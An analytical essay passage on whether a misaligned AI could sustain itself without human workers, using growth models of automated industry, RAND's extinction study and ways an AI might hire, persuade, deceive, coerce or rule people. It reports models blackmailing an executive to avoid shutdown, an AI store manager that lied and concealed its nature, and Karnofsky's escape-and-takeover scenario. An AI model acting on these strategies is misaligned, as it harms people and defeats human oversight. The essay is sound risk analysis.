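A superintelligent AI would presumably need fewer attempts, and it could run many at once. But the critic in the exchange with Byrnes rightly points out that the systems that mastered chess and Go could play millions of games at almost no cost and always learned who had won. Chemistry experiments give slower and less certain answers, some of which depend on facts that nobody has measured. The critic expects the necessary experiments to take at least a year, though any such estimate is a guess. However long they took, the AI would need people to do the experiments and maintain the instruments until robots could run the laboratories, though far fewer people than the chip industry employs.

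## How fast could robots and factories multiply without workers?

If an AI's industry could make everything it needed, including robots and chips, the AI would no longer depend on people to survive. Its power would then depend on how quickly that industry grew. People would have decades to notice and respond if it doubled every ten years, but if it doubled every year, an operation the size of one factory could grow to the size of a thousand in a decade.

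The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought. Companies set that pace by buying robots only where they were better or cheaper than people. Davidson and Hadshar ask how fast robots could multiply once AI controlled them as well as people control their own bodies. They expect AI to direct human workers for a period before then, and they call the paper a rough research note.

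### How long the first doubling might take

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways, both based on today's physical technology.

One method compares factories' yearly output with the value of the factories. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If all that value took the form of new buildings and machines, manufacturers could double their capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar note that complex factories often take more than a year to build and that the calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but that automated factories could run day and night. They also think superhuman AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

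The simple ratio leaves out compounding and wear. New factories could start producing before the two years ended, so capital growing continuously at 48% a year would double in 1.4 years. If a tenth of it wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. A doubling time of one to two years therefore looks reasonable even before any adjustment, but one well below a year depends on the guess about AI management.

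The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so it would do six times as much work. That work would be worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

Binder gets six weeks from a similar calculation. He values the robot's labour at $30 an hour around the clock, or about $260,000 a year, and assumes a price of $30,000. Almost all the difference comes from the price. Unitree already charges less than that, about $13,500 for a child-sized humanoid, and Tesla has reportedly set a target price of $20,000 for its adult-sized Optimus. But a cheap robot pays for itself this quickly only if it can do a person's job, and most of today's robots can't.

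A payback time of five months doesn't mean that robots could double every five months, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, which will make robots for years. A population of robots that doubled every year would need to add as much factory space each year as it already had. Davidson and Hadshar say that if owners normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, recovering it in one would make the yearly cost ten times as high. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive, if it were possible at all.

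They think these problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years. AI could then shorten the doubling time again, to about a year as well, by replacing the people who design and manage production. They put less weight on this estimate than on the first, which seems right because the payback method also values robot labour at today's wages, which would fall as robots became plentiful.

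Davidson and Hadshar's main text gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years". They mention solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, all of which have doubled about every two years. But those industries could draw materials, machines and workers from a much larger economy, whereas a self-reproducing industry would eventually have to make everything itself.

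### Would growth speed up?

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. If robots and factories became half as expensive to make, the same industry could produce twice as many, and its growth rate would double.

Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable data on how quickly robot costs fall as production grows, so they looked at other industries. Hardware makers halved their costs after production doubled 1 to 2.5 times, while energy technologies took 2 to 10 doublings and the American economy as a whole took about three. Computer chips were an exception, at 0.2 doublings. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

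The effect on longer periods is large. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that the doubling time then falls smoothly:

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years |

These figures depend on everything robots need getting cheaper at the same rate. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of factory or machine that improves more slowly could hold back the rest. Some processes also take a fixed amount of time. In the row with three doublings, the tenth doubling takes six and a half weeks, but a chip spends roughly three months in an advanced fab. Costs also fell in the past while technology was improving everywhere, so it is hard to know how much of the fall came from making more of the product.

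Davidson and Hadshar estimate an upper limit on speed by looking at how fast living things multiply. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to be a good model for machines that could rebuild a modern economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

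They also check whether the Earth would fill up with robots first. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10^17 watts to the planet. If robots used 5% of it and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 10^14 of them, a billion times the number of humanoids made by 2025. Depending on the learning curve, the doubling time at that point would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second. Doubling in less than a second is physically absurd, so at least the most optimistic curve cannot continue that far.

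The comparison with animals makes fast replication look easier for robots than it is. Rats eat food that plants have already made, so a rat population is more like von Neumann's machine in its sea of spare parts than like a complete industrial system. Single-celled algae build themselves from sunlight and minerals and can double in less than a day, but they don't have brains. These examples show that reproduction in days is physically possible, but not that machines that mine ore and make chips could reproduce that fast.

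### Binder's model of a self-reproducing economy

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculates the growth rate from the whole supply chain. The calculation uses US government input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

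Binder asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and industry reinvested everything it made. His central equation is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

- *x* is a list of how much each sector produces, in dollars a year.
- *A* is a table of the goods each sector uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars.
- *D* is a table of the machines and buildings each sector must replace every year because they have worn out, per dollar of output.
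- *B* is a table of the machines and buildings each sector must have in place to produce a dollar of output a year.
- *g* is the growth rate, which is the same for every sector.

In the equation, each sector's output must cover what industry uses up (*Ax*), the replacement of worn-out capital (*Dx*), and the new capital that lets every sector grow at the rate *g* (*gBx*). The equation has no term for people's consumption because Binder at first sets it to zero.

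With only one sector, the letters become ordinary numbers and the equation gives

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *b*

Suppose that producing a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of goods (*a* = 0.5) and wears out 10 cents of capital (*d* = 0.1). That leaves 40 cents to invest. If producing a dollar of output a year takes 70 cents of capital (*b* = 0.7), investing the 40 cents makes capital grow at a rate of 0.4 / 0.7, or 57% a year. With continuous compounding, capital doubles in ln 2 / 0.57, or 1.2, years.

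With hundreds of sectors, the growth rate also depends on how much each one produces. An economy with plenty of steel but few machine tools would run short of machine tools first, so it could grow faster by moving resources from steel to machine tools. It can't grow any faster once every good runs short at the same growth rate, because expanding one sector would leave another without enough inputs. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result in matrix algebra, guarantees that a connected economy has exactly one such mix of sectors with no negative outputs. The *g* for that mix is the largest feasible growth rate.

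Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense requires only that *g* be above zero without human labour, so an industry that doubled once a century would qualify. Faster growth would affect how soon an AI could overpower people, or recover after losing them.

### The growth rate as costs are added

Binder begins with free labour and then adds other costs one at a time. The results depend on how many hours factories run, so the table gives doubling times for today's hours, for the round-the-clock working of a wartime emergency (with stops for maintenance), and for factories that never stop. The growth rates in the second column are for emergency hours:

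| Costs included | Growth rate | Doubling time, today's hours | Emergency hours | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Plus robots and compute | 0.79 | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Plus construction delays | 0.59 | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Plus consumption | 0.32 | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

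Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between emergency hours and around the clock. That gives a doubling time of 9 to 14 months, before subtracting consumption.

Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers, since it needs no sleep or weekends. He bases the computing power needed to control it on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations a second may be enough to match a human brain. On that basis, one server with eight H100s replaces about 130 workers, or 16 per chip, well within the range implied by the earlier estimates for New Carlisle.

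Raising both costs tenfold lengthens the doubling time from 11 to 18 months at emergency hours. Renting one of Binder's servers costs about $140,000 a year, or roughly $1,100 for each worker it replaces. But at the top of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, the cost would be about $108,000 per worker, more than the $70,000 a year that Binder assumes the worker is paid. These doubling times therefore depend on automation being cheap, which is probably a safe assumption if AI already does most office work cheaply.

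Faster growth would force miners to use poorer deposits. The copper content of ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%. Binder models this by increasing the capital that mines need. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. Oil and gas matter much more. If extracting them took 10 times as much capital, growth would fall to 0.41 a year.

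Oil would also run short within a few doublings. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 billion to 1,000 billion barrels, out of about 1,500 billion that remain recoverable. With current technology, a fivefold increase would need more oil than exists. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

**Electrification.** Binder therefore models an economy that runs entirely on electricity, without fossil fuels. At projected 2030 costs, growth at emergency hours would be 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries. These figures exclude construction delays, yet they are lower than the 0.59 in the table above, which includes them, so the table seems to understate how much leaving fossil fuels would slow growth. With delays, a doubling time of about 20 months looks more realistic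 for an electric economy, and Binder says elsewhere that it would be closer to two years than one.

**Construction delays.** Capital does nothing useful while a factory is unfinished, and this costs more when everything else is growing fast. If new capital takes *L* years to start work, it has to support an economy that has grown by a factor of *e*^(*gL*) in the meantime. In the one-sector example, *g* must therefore satisfy

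*g* × *e*^(*gL*) = 0.57

A six-month delay lowers *g* to 0.46, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.31. The pattern is similar in Binder's full model. For his table, he assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The delay for a building is about half its construction time, because most of the materials arrive after work begins. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years.

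**Consumption.** The last row of the table uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save. In a simpler version, Binder finds that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The row would not apply to a misaligned AI that had killed everyone, because it could reinvest everything its industry produced. If the AI ruled over living people, it would have to leave them at least enough to survive, or however much their cooperation required.

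### Getting there from today's economy

The growth rates in the table apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries for fast growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today and construction 4.7%, but in Binder's fast-growing economy they make up 17% and nearly 20%. Binder modelled the transition separately, with 71 sectors. Starting from full automation, electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. It grows slowly because power stations need a lot of capital and the industry is already large. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

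Suppose an automated industry started with 50,000 humanoid robots, about as many as Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship in 2026, and grew steadily without support from the existing economy. A thousandfold increase, to 50 million, would take ten doublings, or about 12 years at 1.2 years each. If each robot then did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, they could replace 200 million full-time workers, more than the American workforce.

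The existing economy could shorten this by building more robots and factories for the new industry. If *R* is the number of robots and people add *I* robots a year from outside, then

d*R*/d*t* = *gR* + *I*

| Robots added from outside each year | Time to reach 50 million |
|---|---|
| None | 12 years |
| 100,000 | 9.4 years |
| 1 million | 5.8 years |
| 10 million | 2.3 years |

Making ten million robots a year would be ambitious but not unrealistic, since the world makes around 90 million motor vehicles a year. Outside investment helps most at the beginning, when there are too few robots to build much themselves.

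The calculation assumes that every robot comes with its share of mines, power stations and factories. In the fast-growing economy Binder describes, robots account for only 1.4% of output, so industry would produce about $70 of other goods for each dollar of robots. Shipping 50,000 humanoids to customers around the world would therefore not create a self-reproducing industry of 50,000 robots.

An AI that killed everyone early would also lose the human investment that makes growth fast. If it had a complete but small industry, it might still reach 50 million robots in 12 years. An AI that waited while people built robots for it could get there in half the time or less, which gives a patient AI another reason to leave people alive, at least for a while.

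### How far to trust the model

The most recent detailed tables are from 2017, and Binder assumes that industry keeps using the methods of that year. This makes the estimate cautious in some ways. Employers in 2017 spent money on offices, staff canteens and drivers' cabs that robots would not need, and Binder says letting methods change would make growth considerably faster. But fabs began using EUV machines for large-scale production only around 2019, so the tables contain little information about how to make the most advanced chips.

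Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, in effect assuming that it makes the goods it imported in 2017 by the average methods of American firms in the same sector. This is reasonable for steel or furniture, but no American company makes EUV machines. The general result doesn't depend on American data. With free labour and today's hours, Binder finds growth rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable.

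Coarse data could hide a chokepoint. The model has 398 sectors, but its figures for capital needs cover only about 70 industries. A chip factory therefore gets the same ratio of capital to output as the whole computer and electronics industry, although chip factories are unusually expensive. Coarse data can also make growth look slower. When Binder used tables with only 45 sectors, the modelled American growth rate fell from 0.61 to 0.54 a year.

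A hidden chokepoint slows growth much more if it cannot expand quickly, however much is invested in it, than if it just needs a lot of capital. Suppose that 0.5% of output in the one-sector example came from chip equipment that needed ten times as much capital as everything else. Growth would fall only from 0.57 to 0.55 a year. Now suppose that the equipment's makers could expand by only 20% a year, perhaps because few people or machines had the necessary skills. Any industry that needed a fixed amount of their equipment per unit of output would then take 3.8 years to double, however much capital it had. Binder's model leaves out this kind of limit, because any sector in it can expand once it has the right inputs. The difficulties with tacit knowledge at ASML and TSMC suggest that real sectors might not be able to.

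Chips might not be the first thing to limit growth, however. By Binder's estimate of the compute a robot needs, 50 million robots working nonstop would require about 13 million H100s, fewer than the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. An AI that controlled most of those chips might therefore be able to double its robots ten times before chip production limited it, as long as the chips kept working and it did not need them for something else. If each robot needed ten times as much compute, the AI would run out of chips much earlier.

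The equation also leaves out economies of scale. If every sector shrank by the same factor, *g* would stay the same, so a tiny economy could grow as fast as a large one. Real factories cannot shrink so easily. An advanced fab costs more than $10 billion and is economical only at high volumes, and an AI with a thousand robots could not build a proportionally smaller one. It would need much simpler methods until its industry was large enough to support a fab, and nobody has measured how fast an industry using those methods grows. The model therefore describes a nation's automated industry much better than a small group of machines rebuilding after a catastrophe.

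Binder's most important assumption is full automation. Everything an industry needs appears somewhere in the tables, so by assuming that machines do all the work, he also assumes that they can produce everything they need. The calculation cannot show whether machines will be able to replace the last technicians in a chip factory or a power station.

### What if people still do some of the work?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the main economic case against rapid growth. They argue that some tasks act as weak links, which limit output however well machines do everything else. A simplified version of their equation is

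*Y* = [∫ *Y_i*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) d*i*]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *Y* is total output, *Y_i* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, and *σ* is again an elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set *σ* at 0.3. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of the others.

Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of today's costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

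(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*))

Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise total output by less than 1%. If machines took over all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of output, the gain would be a little under 20%. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, output would multiply by only 3.6. After that, growth would depend on how fast people improved at the remaining 5%.

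Binder replies that people who lost their old jobs could do the work that remained. If only one task in 20 still needed people, 20 times as many people could do it, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. At 1.2 years per doubling, that growth would take a little over five years. He expects AI to learn most of the remaining tasks by then.

The two results look contradictory, but they follow from different assumptions about the displaced workers. In the 3.6-fold calculation, Jones and Tonetti leave the number of people doing the remaining tasks unchanged. The table shows how their equation responds when everyone moves to those tasks, assuming that people were spread evenly across all tasks before:

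| *σ* | Gain if displaced workers stay idle | Gain if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1× | 20× |
| 0.2 | 2.1× | 42× |
| 0.3 | 3.6× | 72× |
| 0.5 | 20× | 400× |

Binder's twentyfold figure is therefore the most cautious value in the last column. The main difficulty is whether workers could move into the remaining tasks. A laid-off accountant could probably learn within weeks to carry parts around a fab, but might need years to learn to align the mirrors in an EUV machine. If the last 5% of tasks mostly required rare skills, far fewer than 20 times as many people would be able to do them. Better training, perhaps by AI, would reduce the problem.

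Even if Binder's reply is right about growth, people would still be essential. If humans did one task in 20, output could rise twentyfold but would fall to zero if everyone died, so the economy would not have reached what Cotra calls adequacy. Weak links could therefore stop an AI from surviving alone even if they didn't prevent an industrial explosion. But the AI would need only a twentieth as many people per unit of output, so they would be easier to hire or coerce.

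Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may make dangers arrive sooner even as they delay the benefits, because breaking a single link can do great damage. For example, an AI that was superhuman only at software could still help someone attack the financial system. An AI's own industry would have the same weakness, since people could do it a lot of harm by disabling one essential factory.

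### Possible or likely?

Binder discusses his model in a podcast interview, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Someone who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder largely accepts this limit in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

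Jones and Tonetti's model can also produce explosive growth, depending on how fast automation proceeds. If automation continues at its past pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, output in the model becomes infinite around 2060, once machines take over the last tasks. Output cannot actually become infinite, but both sides agree that removing the last human tasks could transform growth.

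They disagree about how soon that will happen. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, attributes almost all of the disagreement to different forecasts of when robots will match a typical person at general physical work. The blogger expects this around 2030, while Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. Once people are no longer the weak links, the blogger says, the elasticity that drives Jones and Tonetti's slow growth stops mattering, and energy or other physical constraints limit growth instead.

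History gives only limited help in predicting when weak links will disappear. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how quickly tasks moved from people to machines. From this they infer that machines' productivity at their tasks rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. When they halve the estimated rate of automation, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a critique of an earlier draft, that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, companies would have strong reasons to concentrate research on whichever tasks were holding them back. This would remove weak links sooner, though money and research cannot guarantee a robot that repairs EUV machines by any particular year.

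## Could an AI take power while it still needs people?

Even if fabs and power stations need human technicians for decades, an AI could rule the technicians, as kings ruled the farmers and soldiers they depended on. Being needed gives workers some bargaining power, but how much depends on how soon the ruler would be harmed if they stopped working and on whether they can act together.

An AI would be weaker than a king in some ways. A king whose subjects stopped work could live off his stores for months, but a data centre without grid power stops when its generators run out of fuel. Kings also rule through soldiers and officials who get a share of the proceeds. An AI without robots would have to recruit people like that, and they might worry about what would happen to them once it had robots.

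Unlike any king, an AI would not grow old or leave a disputed succession, and copies of it could watch every worker at once, so it would need fewer officials. Even cruel kings had a reason to keep most of their subjects alive, because they could not manufacture replacements, but an AI would have that reason only until its robots could do the work.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer explains in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

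They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. They don't think nuclear weapons would be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, because people are so numerous and spread out.

Disease looked more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To leave fewer than 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995%. His team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, but that the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

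The third method was to manufacture greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons, less than the plastic people produce each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, says the researchers considered this a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, but found it unclear how an AI would help cause it.

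Vermeer's overall verdict is that extinction would be very hard to cause, though not impossible, and that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need all of the following:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

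The last requirement matters because the killing would take a long time. In the disease scenario, the report says, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would then lose power while some of its targets were still alive. So RAND and AI Impacts largely agree on extinction.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on such risks, replied that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and over any period. Conquerors seldom need to kill many people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one for every 8,000 people in the country.

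This reply is right about timing. An AI in secure control could leave people running the power stations while it built robots, so it could meet RAND's last requirement *after* taking power. The Dutch example is less convincing. The bombing ended the fighting because a German army was already inside the country and German aircraft could have destroyed other cities, and an AI would need some equivalent. The reply also doesn't refute RAND's arithmetic, since Vermeer's team deliberately studied extinction, not loss of control.

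### Hiring people

The simplest way for an AI to get human labour is to pay for it. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency. The Decoder reports that one agent offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a busy place with a sign saying that an AI was paying them to hold it. By the middle of that month, more than 518,000 people had signed up, according to WIRED figures cited in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, but there were far fewer tasks. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Many people seem willing to do at least small jobs for an AI, but few AIs have both money and useful work to offer them.

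Andon Labs, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI agents, has tested an agent as a longer-term employer. It gave the agent, called Luna, $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes offering work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers.

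Luna was a poor manager. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, so one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs told Luna to look up its rules. The shop has not yet made a profit. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the wages, so the staff didn't have to trust an AI to pay them.

Hiring ten million workers to run the AI production stack, at $40,000 each, would cost $400 billion a year, and no AI has shown that it can earn anything close to that. But most of the necessary workers already have jobs, and their employers pay them out of sales to customers. An AI that controlled those employers would take over both the payroll and the income that covers it.

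### Persuasion

Some people might help an AI because it had convinced them they should. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

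The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

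The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead, measured within each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1. When the researchers also limited the AI to the debaters' own message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The experiments tested only text. The AI's normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, and its persuasive advantage seems to come from making more factual claims. A worker listening through an earpiece on a factory floor could not take in words that fast, so an AI might be no better than a good human speaker at persuading workers by voice.

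The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports another set of experiments, in which a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effects on what people thought and on what they did were uncorrelated, so a large shift in opinion doesn't predict whether people will act on it.

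Signing a petition or giving 21 pence is a much smaller commitment than working in a power station for years. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

An AI would therefore have to keep persuading people, but that could take little time. With 7 million copies, the middle estimate for the New Carlisle data centre, it could hold a 14-minute conversation with each of 10 million workers in about 20 minutes. Nobody has tested on a workforce whether repeated conversations would keep working or just annoy people.

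### Deception

An AI doesn't need workers' support if they don't know they are working for an AI. Luna, an AI store manager, did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that telling them would put off good candidates. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna also lied about what it had done in the shop.

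*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested deception over a longer period. For seven days, participants exchanged messages with either a human operator or an AI agent posing as a person, as romance scammers do. They reported more trust in the AI, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. People were also bad at spotting falsehoods in Hackenburg's experiments. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

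These experiments show AI deceiving people one at a time, for a week at most. The best evidence about large workforces is historical. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. They had ordinary-looking jobs and trusted the government that employed them. Someone who maintains a substation or packs quartz has even less reason to ask what the work is for.

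However, a secret gets harder to keep as more people are in a position to discover it. If each worker had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of discovering the truth and proving it, a conspiracy with 1,000 workers would have about a 1% chance of being exposed each year. With a million workers, the expected number of exposures would be about ten a year. Deception would also stop working once an AI ruled openly.

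### Threats

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 leading models as email agents for fictional companies. In one test, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair in most runs. The researchers had designed the test to leave few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and the executive was fictional, so the test shows that models can produce blackmail threats but not that people would give in to them.

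Criminals have shown that coercion can produce office work on a large scale. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes romance scams that depend on trafficked or coerced workers, who live in guarded compounds and handle dozens of conversations at once. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be forced to do this kind of work. Most of it follows a script, but coercion has also produced skilled work: the Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber while imprisoned.

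All of these workers had human guards. An AI without robots would also need guards, and would have to pay, persuade or threaten them too. It could use fewer guards, because cameras and software can watch people cheaply, and it could threaten from anywhere to cut off someone's money or expose their secrets. But such threats work best on a few people with a lot to lose, and millions of technicians facing the same threat would at least share a grievance.

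### Taking over institutions

An AI that controlled an employer could direct the existing workers without recruiting anyone. Technicians take instructions from managers, who answer to a board and to the law. If instructions came through the usual channels and they were paid on time, few workers would have reason to ask who was really in charge.

People have begun to give AI systems formal authority. Andon Labs runs a café where a lead AI agent hired a barista by itself and directs other agents that handle purchasing and logistics. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement. A decree made the prime minister responsible for how the system worked. In both cases, the people who granted the authority could take it back. No AI is known to have gained control of a large institution against its owners' wishes.

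The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that to do so, these systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report came out in February, before the Hugging Face attack. That attack involved planning and concealment, though it did not bring OpenAI's agents close to controlling an institution.

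### Workers with earpieces

An AI in control of an industry would also have to get its people to do the work well. In a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar describe AI-directed human labour as the first stage of an industrial explosion, in which people do physical work on an AI's detailed instructions. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch and advise each of them as they worked. The AI would also use the data to reorganise whole factories. This needs better AI but not better robots, so it could begin long before machines could replace the workers.

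Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3× | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2× | People whose office jobs AI has taken would move to physical work |

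The three factors multiply to 12, which the paper rounds to about 10. It treats all three as uncertain, though it also allows for AI making workers better than today's best.

The total may be too high. Top firms are productive partly because they have better workers and machines, so the first two factors probably overlap. The extra manual workers would also need tools. If labour accounted for 60% of output in the usual economic formula, doubling the workers without adding machines would raise output by only about 50%.

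Only the first two factors reduce the number of people an AI would need for a given amount of output, and together they reduce it about sixfold. If the AI would otherwise need tens of millions of people, as Cotra guesses, it would still need millions.

The estimate also assumes that people cooperate. Davidson and Hadshar say the speed of the change would depend on regulation and how well people adapted, but their productivity figures come from employees who chose their jobs and could lose them. Forced workers might follow instructions slowly or badly, and cameras won't always catch faults such as a slightly loose bolt.

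Even so, this way of working would shift bargaining power towards the AI. A newcomer with an earpiece could replace a skilled worker much sooner than an untrained person could today. The cameras would also record the tacit knowledge that made the skilled worker hard to replace.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky argued in a 2022 essay that AI systems would not need to be smarter than people to defeat them. He asked readers to suppose that AIs with roughly human abilities coordinated against humanity, setting aside why they would. He estimated that there would be several hundred million copies, more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He wrote that people would have good reason to worry if that many skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

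People could switch off the servers, so Karnofsky argues that the AIs would first look for a safe base, which he calls an AI headquarters. They might recruit human allies through trickery, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment later, and have them buy property and rent servers. Since people would officially own everything, the authorities might not notice anything odd. Or the AIs might exploit security holes to use a company's own data centre while appearing to do their assigned work.

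The AIs would use the base to earn money, buy more computing power, and develop weapons or build robots. AIs elsewhere would mostly behave well in the meantime, as people do before a revolution, and join in once an attack looked likely to succeed. Karnofsky thought that keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because a single escaped AI could rent hardware and copy itself.

Coordination is the least certain part of this. A reader pointed out that even a small difference in goals might prevent powerful AIs from cooperating. Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but that AIs developed by very similar methods would probably resemble one another. The Hugging Face attack gives his view some support, because hundreds of agents joined in, although they came from a single company and were not trying to seize power. Another reader expected people to unite against AIs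 more readily than the two sides in a civil war would, because almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover, but conceded that humanity's record on global problems is poor.

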